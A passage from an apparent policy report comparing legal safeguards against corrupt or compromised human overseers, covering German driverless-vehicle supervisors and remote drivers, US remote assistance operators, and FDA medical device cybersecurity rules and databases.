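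The check also depends on how well the vehicle recognises people. Fischer (2025), in slides from the German Aerospace Center's Institute of Transportation Systems, thinks a vehicle can detect people and reliably tell them from objects only with great technical effort. Fischer was discussing another requirement of section 1e, on how a vehicle should act when it can't avoid all harm, but judging whether a manoeuvre would endanger someone takes much the same ability.

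A supervisor can also cause harm by doing nothing. She might ignore a warning that the vehicle has a fault, or not contact passengers after it stops, even though section 1f requires her to. The law partly guards against this by requiring the vehicle to stop by itself when it reaches the limits of its abilities or has a fault that impairs its driving. But if the vehicle doesn't detect the problem and the supervisor does nothing, only the passengers are left to act.

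An intruder who takes control of the vehicle's software may be able to remove the check. The arrangement protects against a compromised supervisor only while the vehicle works properly, and the supervisor is there partly in case it doesn't. The scheme therefore depends on the manufacturer's duty to secure the vehicle. An independent stop control would also help, since a stop order that passes through compromised software may have no effect, but Section 1e doesn't expressly require one.

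The rule is hard to apply to an AI system that has no safe state. A shuttle that stops by mistake usually does less harm than one that moves by mistake. The welfare office has no such safe default, because paying may reward a fraudster and withholding payment may leave an honest family without money. A legislature could still copy part of the German design by requiring more checks on the overseer's orders that would do more harm if they were false.

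### Vetting supervisors and inspecting equipment

The AFGBV regulates the supervisor as well as the link. Section 14 requires her to have a qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the vehicle's manufacturer and a driving licence. She must also be reliable, which the authority that approves the vehicle's operating area assesses using a criminal-record certificate and extracts from the driving registers. More than three penalty points disqualify her. If the keeper changes supervisors, it must tell the authority immediately, and the new supervisor must meet the same requirements.

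This is the closest any law discussed so far comes to a specific rule against corrupt overseers, though it is a modest one. A certificate may reveal an applicant's fraud conviction, but it doesn't reveal gambling debts or a threat someone makes later. The rule may be aimed mainly at reckless or unreliable staff, since it also requires driving records. The AFGBV doesn't require a second person to approve risky orders, a confidential way to report threats, or checks on a sample of released manoeuvres.

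Section 14 also lets the supervisor use assistants, who may release manoeuvres if they have a driving licence. Assistants need at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training ends with a test on simulated breakdowns. They must be "suitable", but the section expressly requires a criminal-record certificate only from the supervisor. An authority could reasonably demand one from assistants too, because someone trying to corrupt the oversight will target whoever is easiest to reach.

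Section 13 requires the keeper to provide rooms and computer systems that are suitable for the supervisor's duties. A control room that any visitor can enter is arguably unsuitable, but the section doesn't mention intruders, and an inspector who thought mainly about ergonomics could approve it. To get approval for an operating area, the keeper must also prove that a supervisor can deactivate the vehicle there at all times. The authority must withdraw the approval if this is no longer certain, which gives the keeper a strong commercial reason to protect its control room even without a detailed rule.

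The AFGBV relies on specialists to inspect the equipment itself. The manufacturer submits a security plan to the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which must involve the national cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security, in its review. The transport authority also tests whether the manufacturer has put the plan into practice in the vehicle, although it may check only samples. It involves the security agency again when it monitors vehicles already on the road. The AFGBV does not expressly give the security agency the power to block an approval.

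Annex 1 no. 15 sets the standard for the plan by adopting most of UN Regulation No. 155, an international set of rules on vehicle cybersecurity. Annex 1 no. 16 requires the radio links to be encrypted with open and established methods. The AFGBV thus states the duty in the law on driverless vehicles and takes the details from general cybersecurity rules, without creating a separate technical standard for oversight. A legislature could choose the same combination for AI.

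Inspection before approval could delay security fixes. Under section 4, any change to an approved vehicle needs the transport authority's permission before use. Read literally, this includes a software update that closes a security hole. The rule stops a manufacturer from quietly weakening a vehicle's protection, but it could leave vehicles exposed while an official reviews the update.

German industry has complained about the administrative burden, though mostly about other parts of it. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, an association of digital companies, argues that keepers and supervisors shouldn't have to supply register extracts that the authorities can obtain themselves. An authority could obtain these extracts itself and still carry out the vetting.

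Bitkom also asks for a practical reading of the rule on removing stopped vehicles. If a vehicle in the minimal-risk state endangers traffic, the AFGBV requires that it be removed from the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data. Otherwise, the supervisor must find out why the vehicle stopped, and whether it needed to, before letting it drive on. These checks matter after an attack, because restarting every shuttle at once might give an intruder access to them again. They can also make a false stop slow to undo.

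### Remote drivers

Germany has also allowed remote driving since 1 December 2025, under the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025). A remote driver steers the vehicle from a control station and is legally its driver. She has more control than an overseer, and could do more damage if somebody corrupted her or took over her controls.

The rules for remote drivers are therefore stricter in some ways. The driver and the control equipment must be physically in Germany, while technical supervisors face no express rule about where they work. This requirement makes it easier for German officials to inspect the control station and for prosecutors to pursue anyone who bribes or threatens a driver. The driver must also be employed by the vehicle's keeper, be at least 21 years old, and have held a European driving licence of the right class for three years. She may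 drive only one vehicle at a time.

The regulation also limits delay, defined as the time a camera picture takes to appear on the driver's screen plus the time her command takes to reach the vehicle's controls. If the delay exceeds 0.2 seconds, the vehicle has to slow down so that it travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers about 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the permitted speed falls to 50 × 0.2 / 0.25, or 40 kilometres an hour.

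This safety rule also protects against some attackers, because the vehicle responds to the delay it measures, whether the cause is a crowded mobile network or deliberate interference. The rule does not protect against a command that arrives on time from the wrong person, so the regulation separately requires a security plan for the whole remote-driving system. The security agency also helps monitor these vehicles.

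### Early evidence from Germany

There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works. Germany's parliamentary research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reviewed the law and the market in *Autonomes Fahren* (May 2026). It found that companies had not yet introduced driverless vehicles on a significant scale, although many German cities were running trials with public transport. Some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis in 2026. EU approval for such vehicles was limited to small series of at most 1,500 a year.

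The trials may be less informative about the security of remote oversight than their number suggests. Under section 1i of the Road Traffic Act, a supervisor on site must constantly monitor a driverless vehicle that has a testing permit. That supervisor can see the street directly and so depends less on a screen than a remote supervisor does. Good results would therefore be weak evidence that the remote channel can withstand an attack.

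The slow start isn't good evidence that the security rules are too strict, either. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that, according to studies and companies, the biggest obstacle is the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards, which prevents manufacturers from selling the same vehicle outside Germany. A new national duty can add to this problem if every country writes its own, but Germany's use of an international cybersecurity regulation should reduce it.

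The Road Traffic Act also required the transport ministry to evaluate the 2021 rules after the end of 2023. The evaluation was to cover, in particular, the development of driverless vehicles, data protection and the lessons of the testing permits. Those lessons could include attacks on supervisors or radio links, but the Act doesn't list such attacks as a subject. It also doesn't require the authorities to publish the tampering reports they receive. Researchers will find it hard to judge the security duty if these reports, which are the best evidence, stay unpublished.

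The remote-driving regulation is better designed for learning. Each keeper must have independent researchers study how remote driving affects road safety and the remote drivers, and whether the regulation's requirements are appropriate. Interim reports are due each year, and a final report is due three years after a vehicle's registration. The regulation expires on 30 November 2030, so the ministry will have to decide by then whether to renew it. As part of that decision, officials can ask whether anyone has tried to interfere with the vehicles, and what stopped them.

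German liability law may also encourage security. The keeper must compensate victims of an accident even if it wasn't at fault, unless an extraordinary outside event (force majeure) caused the accident. The supervisor is liable only if she breaches her duties intentionally or negligently. A keeper that must pay for accidents caused by a bribed supervisor's orders has a reason to make bribery harder, although insurance weakens that reason.

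### Remote assistance in the United States

American companies also employ people to help their driverless vehicles from a distance. A remote assistance operator advises the vehicle without steering it, for example by telling it how to interpret a confusing road closure. In February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask about these workers. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* presents the seven companies' answers and finds no federal standards governing remote assistance.

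US states can set their own rules for driverless vehicles. When California first allowed driverless testing in 2018, it required a communication link to a remote operator who monitored the vehicle. A company that wanted to offer its vehicles to the public had to certify that the vehicles met industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks and false commands. Where no state rule applies, a company decides for itself whether to employ operators, whom to hire and how to protect the link.

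The companies' designs resemble the German rules in two respects. All seven told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, which is roughly what section 1e(2) no. 5 requires. Several also said that their vehicles often stop in a safe place if they can't reach an operator in time, much as no. 10 requires when a link breaks. The German requirements therefore don't seem unusual. But a German manufacturer has to satisfy an authority that its vehicle does these things, and no federal standard requires that of an American company.

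All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their operators intervene, whereas in Germany the keeper must record when and how often a supervisor releases a manoeuvre, and give the figures to the authorities if they need them. Without such figures, neither regulators nor the public can tell how much an attacker could gain by corrupting the people who intervene. Frequent interventions mean an attacker could gain more, though they don't prove that a vehicle is unsafe.

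Unlike the other companies' operators, who only advise, Tesla's can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. German law would probably treat them as remote drivers, who face stricter rules on employment and location.

Markey criticises Waymo most. Half of its remote assistance operators work overseas, while none of the other six companies uses overseas operators. A Waymo executive had told a Senate hearing in February that the company has operators in the Philippines. Overseas operators need a local driving licence but not an American one.

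Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas operators and 150 milliseconds for those in the United States. The company argued that network infrastructure matters more than physical distance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office thinks Waymo's own figures undermine this argument.

Waymo's overseas links are slower, but the figures don't show that they are dangerous. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator, more than Waymo's overseas average, and none of its operators work abroad, so infrastructure evidently affects delay too. Markey's report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has found a corresponding limit for remote assistance. Another tenth of a second matters little when a car has already stopped for advice. Germany's limit of 0.2 seconds doesn't show whether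 Waymo's delays are safe, since it applies to people who steer and counts the delay in both directions.

For security, it matters more who can supervise overseas operators. The report warns that foreign laws may govern their work instead of American cybersecurity and data protection requirements. This concern is reasonable, since American police would find it harder to investigate a bribe paid in Manila than one in Phoenix. But if, as the report finds, there is no federal standard for remote assistance, an operator in Phoenix doesn't have to meet one either. Moving the work back to the United States would improve oversight of the operators only if somebody vetted them and inspected their control rooms.

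An American driving licence wouldn't fill that gap. It is useful evidence that an operator knows the local traffic rules, but it doesn't show whether he would take a bribe. The inquiry's questions to the companies also covered their cybersecurity standards, yet none of the report's five main findings describes their answers. The report contains more about where operators sit and how fast their links are than about how well anyone protects the operators and links.

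### The school bus

One case raises doubts about the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore bad advice. According to Markey's report, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal transport accident investigator, found that a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote assistance operator and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Passing a bus then is illegal because children may be crossing the road.

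Waymo had told Markey on 17 February 2026, before the safety board's account of 3 March, that its driving system can reject operators' suggestions. The two accounts are compatible, since a system that can reject suggestions may still accept a bad one. In his report, Markey asks whether the operator had an American licence, whether the link was too slow and why the vehicle followed the advice, but he doesn't answer these questions.

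One case can't show how often such checks fail, and nothing in the report suggests that the operator acted deliberately. But if an honest mistake can lead a vehicle past a stopped school bus, a bribed operator or someone with a stolen login could presumably cause the same thing on purpose.

The German rule might not have prevented it either. A supervisor can approve manoeuvres that break traffic rules, and the vehicle has to reject only those that would endanger people. If its sensors had detected no child near the bus, the vehicle might have classified the manoeuvre as harmless, even though the school bus rule is meant to protect children whom nobody has seen yet.

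Section 1e(2) no. 5 mentions only manoeuvres that the supervisor sets, but the case also involved false information. An operator who wrongly tells a vehicle that a bus isn't loading children hasn't ordered a manoeuvre. The vehicle chooses one itself, based on the false information. A law that limits what a compromised overseer can do would therefore need to cover the information she gives as well as her orders. Where the vehicle's cameras can show whether the bus's stop sign is out, the law could require the vehicle to stay stopped whenever the cameras contradict her.

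## How US medical device guidance made security part of safety, 2005 to 2026

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medical devices in the United States. The law requires a reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and it had no section on cybersecurity until 2023. But since 2005 the FDA has asked manufacturers to deal with weaknesses that could let intruders or malicious software into their devices. It has done this mainly through guidance, documents in which it explains how it interprets the law and what it recommends.

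Guidance isn't binding. The FDA explains in these documents that "should" marks a recommendation, and that a company may comply with the law in another way. But manufacturers have a good reason to answer the questions that the FDA recommends answering, because they need its permission to sell most devices with significant risks. Usually they file a 510(k), an application showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers of the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, must apply for premarket approval and supply their own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

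### Weak software as a quality problem

The FDA's *Cybersecurity for Networked Medical Devices Containing Off-the-Shelf (OTS) Software* (2005) is five pages of questions and answers about devices that connect to a network and contain software the manufacturer bought from someone else, such as a commercial operating system. The FDA was worried mainly about viruses and worms. It wrote the guidance for manufacturers but thought hospitals' network administrators might also find it useful.

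A blood analyser may run on a commercial operating system with a flaw that could let outsiders in. The FDA reasoned that such a flaw could lead to unwanted changes in the analyser's software, which could affect the device's safety and effectiveness. A regulation on manufacturing quality already required companies to look for problems, correct them and prevent new ones. The manufacturer therefore had to treat the flaw like any other defect, even if nobody had yet broken into an analyser.

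The FDA didn't need a new statute to treat security as part of safety, because its argument depends on what a weakness could do to the device, not on who might exploit it. The argument that "effectively" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act already covers attacks has the same form.

Under the guidance, manufacturers were also responsible for the whole device, including software they had bought. Hospitals were not to alter a device without asking its manufacturer, because most lacked the design information and technical staff to maintain the software themselves.

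A manufacturer might hesitate to fix a flaw if every fix needed a new application. The FDA said that companies usually didn't have to submit a security patch for review or report it, as long as they tested the change and kept a record. It repeated this in 2013, 2014 and 2016. Germany's rules for driverless vehicles, by contrast, appear to require permission before a manufacturer changes an approved vehicle.

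### Advice to hospitals and questions before sale

On 13 June 2013 the FDA issued an alert to hospitals as well as manufacturers (reproduced in Healthcare Innovation's *FDA safety communication*, 2013). The FDA had learned of devices infected or disabled by malware, carelessly shared passwords, and security updates that came late or not at all. It knew of no injuries and had no sign that anyone had deliberately targeted a particular device in clinical use.

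The alert covered intruders as well as stray viruses. The FDA recommended that manufacturers limit access to trusted users and design devices to keep their critical functions after a break-in. It recommended that hospitals restrict access to their networks, monitor them for unauthorised use and plan how to keep essential equipment running in a crisis. Neither group had to follow this advice, but the FDA could enforce existing quality and safety duties against manufacturers, while it had no comparable power over hospital networks.

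A day later the FDA released a draft of its next guidance for manufacturers. The final version, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014), brought security into the application to sell a device. The FDA recommended that an application list every security risk the company had considered, deliberate or accidental, and every protection it had chosen, with reasons. It also recommended a table linking the protections to the risks, so that a reviewer could see at once if, for example, a company had listed the risk of a stranger altering a dose but no protection against it. The company should also summarise its plan for updating the software throughout the device's life.

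Several of the recommended protections matter for human oversight. For example, a device might give a nurse different powers from a technician, and it should detect and record intrusions. The FDA also warned that security controls should not unreasonably hinder access to a device used in emergencies. This warning partly answers the objection that securing a stop control could delay an honest person who needs it. However, the FDA set no limit on the delay and left each manufacturer to justify its own balance between security and access.

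### How the 2016 test works

The 2014 guidance covered devices that companies wanted permission to sell. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) covers devices already on the market, including old ones, and gives manufacturers a method for deciding which weaknesses need urgent action. Its recommendations, like those of its predecessors, are not binding, but some of the regulations it explains are.

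A manufacturer first estimates how easily someone could exploit the weakness. It then estimates how badly a patient could be hurt, on a scale of negligible, minor, serious (an injury that needs professional treatment), critical (a permanent impairment or life-threatening injury) and catastrophic (death). It weighs both estimates, along with any protections already in place, to decide whether the risk is controlled (acceptable) or uncontrolled (unacceptable). The FDA recommends choosing one or the other even in borderline cases.

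Ease of exploitation replaces probability in this test. Engineers normally define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company can test a thousand heating elements to see how often they fail, but it can't test how often people will attack its product. Without that data, a common approach is to set the probability to one. Every weakness that could kill then counts as certain to be exploited, so a company with fifty of them can't tell which to fix first. The FDA accepts this approach but suggests using a scoring system instead. Its example considers factors such as whether an attacker must be physically present, how complex the attack is and what access rights it requires.

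Suppose a company makes incubators for premature babies. Nurses at a central desk can read and change the temperature in each incubator through the hospital's network. On 1 March, a researcher tells the company about a weakness that could let anyone on that network change the temperature. Nobody is known to have exploited it.

The weakness is easy to exploit because an attacker needs neither a login nor access to the ward. Since the possible harm is also catastrophic (overheating could kill a premature baby), the risk is uncontrolled.

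By 31 March, 30 days after it learned of the weakness, the company should have told its customers, explained the possible impact, suggested temporary protections and planned a permanent solution. It could suggest disconnecting the incubators from the network and setting the temperature at the bedside, which is similar to a measure in one of the FDA's examples. However, nurses at the central desk would then stop receiving temperature readings and alarms. The FDA advises that a protection shouldn't introduce more risk than the original weakness, so the company would have to consider how well the nurses could watch the babies without the network. Disconnecting might be dangerous on a ward with a single nurse at night, though sensible on one with a nurse beside every incubator.

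By 30 April, day 60, the company should have tested and distributed a fix that makes the risk acceptable.

A binding regulation requires manufacturers to report certain corrections to the FDA, including those for uncontrolled security risks. The FDA does not intend to enforce this requirement if the company meets both deadlines, knows of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the weakness, and actively participates in an organisation through which companies share threat information. A company that misses either deadline must file the report. If it leaves the risk uncontrolled, the FDA may treat the incubator as violating the device statute and take enforcement action.

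A manufacturer might sort different weaknesses in the same incubator as follows.

| What an intruder could do | Ease | Possible harm to the baby | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read old temperature records | High | None | Controlled |
| Change the temperature after opening the casing | Low | Catastrophic | Arguable |
| Change the temperature through the network | High | Catastrophic | Uncontrolled |
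| Silence the alarm at the nurses' desk | High | Depends on a second failure | Depends on how the company defines the alarm's role |

The first result follows from the FDA's definition of patient harm, which covers physical injury and death but not loss of confidential information (Innolitics' *2016 FDA Guidance* (2016), a consultancy's transcript). The company should still consider protecting the records, and privacy law may require it to.

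The test is least clear about the silenced alarm, the case that matters most for human oversight. Silencing the alarm harms the baby only if the heater also fails or the same intruder turns it up. The FDA asks manufacturers to define their device's "essential performance", meaning the clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. The weakness is probably uncontrolled if the company includes the alarm in this definition, but a company that treats the alarm as a convenience could call the same weakness controlled and fix it when it chooses. A security rule for AI oversight that used this test would need to state that alerts and stop controls are essential.

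The 2016 guidance could also be read to cover overseers. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat could exploit, and it lists human behaviour and internal controls among the places where such a weakness may exist, so a nurse who takes bribes might count. But the document's eight worked examples concern malware, open communication ports, a fixed password and other software flaws, and none involves anyone being bribed or threatened. A manufacturer would also struggle to act on the broader reading, because the hospital hires and supervises the nurse.

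### Why Congress legislated anyway

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the device statute, which took effect on 29 March 2023. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* preserve whatever authority the FDA already had to consider cybersecurity as part of safety and effectiveness, so Congress didn't reject the FDA's earlier reasoning. The differences between the old approach and the new one suggest several reasons why lawmakers thought that reasoning insufficient, though the statute doesn't state them.

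Guidance was not binding, so if a company ignored the 2014 recommendations, the FDA had to argue that the device fell short of the general standard of safety and effectiveness. Section 524B lets the FDA check something simpler, such as whether the company has submitted a list of its software. The section also requires assurance that a device is "cybersecure", so the FDA no longer has to trace each weakness to a possible injury.

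The 510(k) process may have been another reason. It compares a new device with an older one, which may date from a time when few manufacturers thought about attackers. A company could argue that its weakly protected monitor was equivalent to an older one with similarly weak protection. The FDA considers cybersecurity when it judges equivalence, but a separate statutory requirement makes this argument much harder to make.

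The quality regulation already required companies to correct problems after sale. Section 524B added specific requirements that they plan for reports from outside researchers and supply security updates on a regular schedule.

### What section 524B requires

Section 524B applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that can connect to the internet, contains software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Anyone who applies to sell such a device must meet three main requirements.

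The applicant must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address weaknesses after the device goes on sale. The plan must include coordinated disclosure, which lets researchers report a weakness to the company and agree with it on when to make the weakness public. In the incubator example, the researcher would know whom to contact, and the company would be ready to respond.

The applicant must also design and maintain processes that provide a reasonable assurance that "the device and related systems" are cybersecure. It must supply updates for both, on a regular cycle it can justify for known unacceptable weaknesses and as soon as possible for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks. The word "uncontrolled" echoes the 2016 test, but Congress didn't adopt the 30- and 60-day limits.

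Finally, the applicant must give the FDA a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components in the device. When a widely used component turns out to have a flaw, the manufacturer can check its lists to see which of its products contain that component. The statute doesn't require the manufacturer to give the list to customers, but the FDA recommends including it in the information they receive.

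Congress didn't define "related systems". In its guidance, the FDA uses the term "medical device system" for a device and the systems it connects to, such as hospital networks, other devices and the servers that supply updates. An incubator's central desk display would probably be a related system, at least if the same company supplies it. Similar wording for AI systems could cover an overseer's screen and its data links, even when they aren't part of the product. But the duty falls on the applicant, who may have little control over a hospital's network.

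The section allows the FDA to add requirements by regulation and to exempt types of device. A legislature that wanted to secure AI oversight without settling every detail could give a regulator the same powers, although companies would have to wait to learn exactly what the law requires.

### The power to refuse an application

The FDA can refuse to accept an incomplete application before the full review begins. If the application is complete but doesn't show that the device is reasonably secure, the FDA can deny permission to sell the device, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025).

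For about six months, the FDA generally did not refuse applications solely because they lacked the new security information. Suzanne Schwartz (2023), in *CDRH Recognizes 10-Year Anniversary of Cybersecurity Program*, noted that this temporary policy expired on 1 October 2023. By then, the FDA believed applicants had had enough time to prepare.

Since the same date, nearly all 510(k) applicants have had to use an electronic form with a cybersecurity section. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency puts an application on hold if this section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments. A hold delays the application, which gives the company a reason to deal with security before it applies. The FDA can also impose a hold without having to prove that a missing document would have hurt someone.

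A completed form is only modest evidence that a device is secure, because a company could submit a well-written plan for updates and then carry it out badly. The advantage of checking before sale is that the company can still change the design, and no patient yet depends on the device.

### Guidance since the statute

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023), a nonbinding guidance document for manufacturers, replaced the 2014 guidance in September 2023. In its notice, the FDA (2023) described adequate cybersecurity, including the device's security within a larger system, as part of a device's safety and effectiveness. The FDA was making explicit what it had inferred from the quality regulation in 2005, when it wrote more cautiously that weaknesses "may represent a risk".

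The FDA had published the draft in April 2022, eight months before Congress passed section 524B. In June 2025 the agency issued a new version with a section on the statute. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025), the official notice, explains that the added section covers who must comply, which devices count and what documents to submit. Manufacturers must follow the statute, but the FDA's recommendations on how to comply with it are still nonbinding.

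The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) replaced this version on 3 February 2026 and is also nonbinding guidance for manufacturers. The main change was to match a new quality regulation that had taken effect the day before. That regulation adopts an international standard for manufacturers' quality management, and the FDA considers its requirements substantially similar to the old ones. Manufacturers therefore probably had to rewrite documents more than redesign devices.

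The current guidance is far more detailed than the seven-page version from 2014. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), another transcript, shows that the FDA wants manufacturers to treat the exploitation of known weaknesses as a reasonably foreseeable way for a device to fail. A similar sentence in the Commission's guidelines would help settle whether "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the EU AI Act includes attacks on oversight.

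The FDA also recommends that applicants describe how an attack could harm several patients at once, according to the trade magazine 24x7. An intruder who reaches the central desk could change the temperature in every incubator, while a nurse's mistake usually affects only one. A similar analysis would suit a control room that can stop a fleet of driverless vehicles.

The amount of security work is supposed to depend on the risk. A standalone thermometer needs few protections. The manufacturer should do much more for one that automatically controls a heater, because a false reading could injure someone without any human decision in between.

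### Hospitals and old devices

Section 524B binds the company that applies to sell a device. It does not require a hospital to install the company's updates, change a password or keep the central desk locked. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* web page says that manufacturers and hospitals share responsibility for security, and advises hospitals to evaluate their networks. The FDA can offer hospitals training videos and plans for responding to attacks, but these rules don't give it the power to withhold anything hospitals need. Hospitals have duties under other laws, including a duty to protect health information, but an incubator's alarm can fail without exposing any information.

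This resembles the division between providers and deployers in the EU AI Act, except that the Act also places some duties on deployers. In the incubator example, the manufacturer supplies the display, the login and the update, while the hospital decides who gets a login and how many nurses work at night. A law that copied section 524B for AI would therefore secure much of the oversight channel but almost none of the oversight personnel.

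Older devices are the other large gap. The section doesn't apply to applications that companies submitted before 29 March 2023, and it covers an older device only if the manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA review. A hospital may therefore have two similar monitors, only one of which had to meet the new requirements.

The rule may even discourage improvements. Suppose a company wants to add a useful alarm to an older monitor, and the change needs FDA review. The company would have to satisfy section 524B for the monitor, so it might decide not to add the alarm. The FDA reduces this effect by asking for less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect security.

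The FDA still has its older powers over these devices. The 2016 guidance expressly covers such devices, and the notes to section 524B preserve the FDA's authority over the cybersecurity of devices it cleared before the statute. But some old devices can't accept updates. The manufacturer can then recommend a temporary protection or a replacement, and the hospital has to pay for the replacement or accept the risk.

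The EU AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market raises the same problem. Software is generally easier to update than a wall-mounted monitor, so such an exemption is harder to justify on technical grounds for AI than for medical devices.

### The EU's device rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, includes security in its safety requirements. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account, and specify the minimum IT security measures needed to run it as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop the devices from working properly. Private testing bodies check the riskier devices before sale, and non-binding EU guidance from 2019 supplies the detail, much as the FDA's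 guidance does. Unlike section 524B, the regulation doesn't expressly require a list of software components. The Cyber Resilience Act requires one for many other digital products but excludes medical devices that the regulation covers. Both the EU and the US place these security duties mainly on manufacturers, so the EU's device rules leave the same gap for hospital staff.

### Complaints, enforcement and effects

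Morgan Lewis criticises the 2025 guidance for not explaining how devices that can't accept updates could comply with section 524B. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to change an old product, because the section requires the company to make updates available. The FDA could reply that Congress exempted such devices until their makers change them, and that a product that can't be updated perhaps shouldn't receive new authorisation. That reply makes sense for patient safety, but it doesn't help a hospital that can't afford to replace a working machine.

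Other comments led the FDA to change its March 2024 draft on section 524B. It added examples to clarify the new terms and explained more fully what a company should submit when a change is unlikely to affect security. It answered concerns about paperwork by pointing to its "least burdensome" policy, under which the information it requests depends on the type of change.

The FDA classified the 2025 guidance as deregulatory. That label makes more sense if the alternative is leaving companies to interpret the statute alone, since clear instructions can save them work. But the guidance has grown from five pages in 2005 to more than fifty in 2026, and a small manufacturer may reasonably find recommendations of that length a burden, whatever their legal status.

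After a device goes on sale, the FDA has stronger tools than guidance. A manufacturer that fails to maintain the required security processes or supply updates commits a prohibited act under the device statute. Inadequate security information for users can also make a device "misbranded", which is another violation. For instance, if the incubator's manufacturer didn't tell hospitals how to configure its network connection safely, the FDA could object to the instructions before an intruder used the connection.

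Morgan Lewis also links the FDA's requirements to the False Claims Act, which lets the federal government recover money from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. A manufacturer that misrepresents its security when selling to a federal hospital might face such a case. This could deter false assurances, but it would do less about a company that admits its security is weak.

The evidence that the rules changed how the FDA works is stronger than the evidence that they made devices more secure. Schwartz reported in October 2023 that the FDA had more than doubled its dedicated cybersecurity staff in three years and set up a centralised programme. The standard application now includes security questions. However, the FDA's FAQ does not include the number of applications the agency has held or refused over security.

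Even figures on refusals would be hard to interpret. Few refusals could mean that manufacturers had improved their devices before applying, or that reviewers accepted weak evidence. If there were many, the devices might be insecure, or companies might just have had trouble with the form. A better test would compare how many serious weaknesses independent researchers find in similar devices from before and after March 2023, given the same amount of searching.

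## What the recall and injury databases could and could not show

Once a medical device is on sale, the FDA learns about its problems mainly from adverse event reports and recalls. An adverse event report describes a death, injury or malfunction that may involve a device. Manufacturers and hospitals must file one in certain cases, and doctors and patients may file voluntarily. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE and keeps a separate database of recalls dating from November 2002. If attackers were hurting patients through medical devices, these databases would be an obvious place to look for evidence.

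### An almost empty record

Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, searched both databases and also read the FDA's weekly enforcement reports from January 2009 to May 2011. The reports contained 1,845 device recalls, of which 605 involved devices with computers. Of those 605 recalls, 301 were due to the computing functions.

A search of the recall database for "security" returned only one case, a radiotherapy system that had apparently failed to restrict access to its calibration settings. A search for "privacy" returned nothing.

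MAUDE had nearly 1,000 terms for describing device problems, and only three related to security or privacy. Kramer and colleagues read every report under these three from January 2000 to November 2011. "Unauthorized access to computer system" had no reports. "Computer system security problem" had four, but three were about worn or loose joint implants and the fourth, about a powered wheelchair, had no description. Of the five reports under "patient data issue", one was relevant. A monitoring system for heart implants had sent a patient's data to a medical practice that wasn't treating the patient. This was a privacy problem, and the report mentioned no injury.

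One of the co-authors also tested the reporting system by sending the FDA a report on 19 July 2011 about a software weakness in an automated external defibrillator, a machine that restarts a heart with an electric shock. The report took nine months to appear in MAUDE. Kramer and colleagues point out that attackers often exploit a new weakness in ordinary computers within hours. A single report can't establish the usual delay, and FDA staff may have given this one low priority because it involved no injured patient. But a hospital that relied on MAUDE for warnings would have learned of the weakness far too late.

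### Why an attack might leave no trace

Evidence from hospitals for US military veterans suggests that attacks do not usually lead to reports that a search could find, so the almost empty record offers little reassurance. The Department of Veterans Affairs kept its own count of malware infections in its 156 medical centres and, according to Kramer and colleagues, detected 142 infections affecting 207 medical devices between January 2009 and December 2011. One of them shut down a heart clinic's equipment, and the hospital had to send patients elsewhere. The nine reports in MAUDE, which covers the whole country, included no malware infections.

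This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The department counted every infection it detected, while adverse event reports cover harm and malfunctions. A virus that uses a scanner's computer to send spam may cause neither. All the infections involved ordinary viruses, not malware designed for medical devices. The department's figures are therefore good evidence that the FDA's databases missed security problems, but not that anyone was trying to hurt patients.

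The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into the reasons in *Medical Devices* (2012). It reported that FDA officials had identified 10 codes in MAUDE that could indicate a security problem. By April 2012, the FDA had not found any such problem in powered implants, such as pacemakers, using these codes. So MAUDE had suitable categories, but they helped only if the person filling in the form recognised a security problem.

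Doctors may not recognise tampering, because their training focuses on clinical problems. In an example from GAO, a doctor reports that a patient had chest pain and a faster heartbeat, but doesn't mention that someone had recently reprogrammed the patient's implant. Nobody who reads the report would then suspect tampering. Even if someone did, FDA officials told GAO that it would be difficult to determine whether anyone had acted maliciously.

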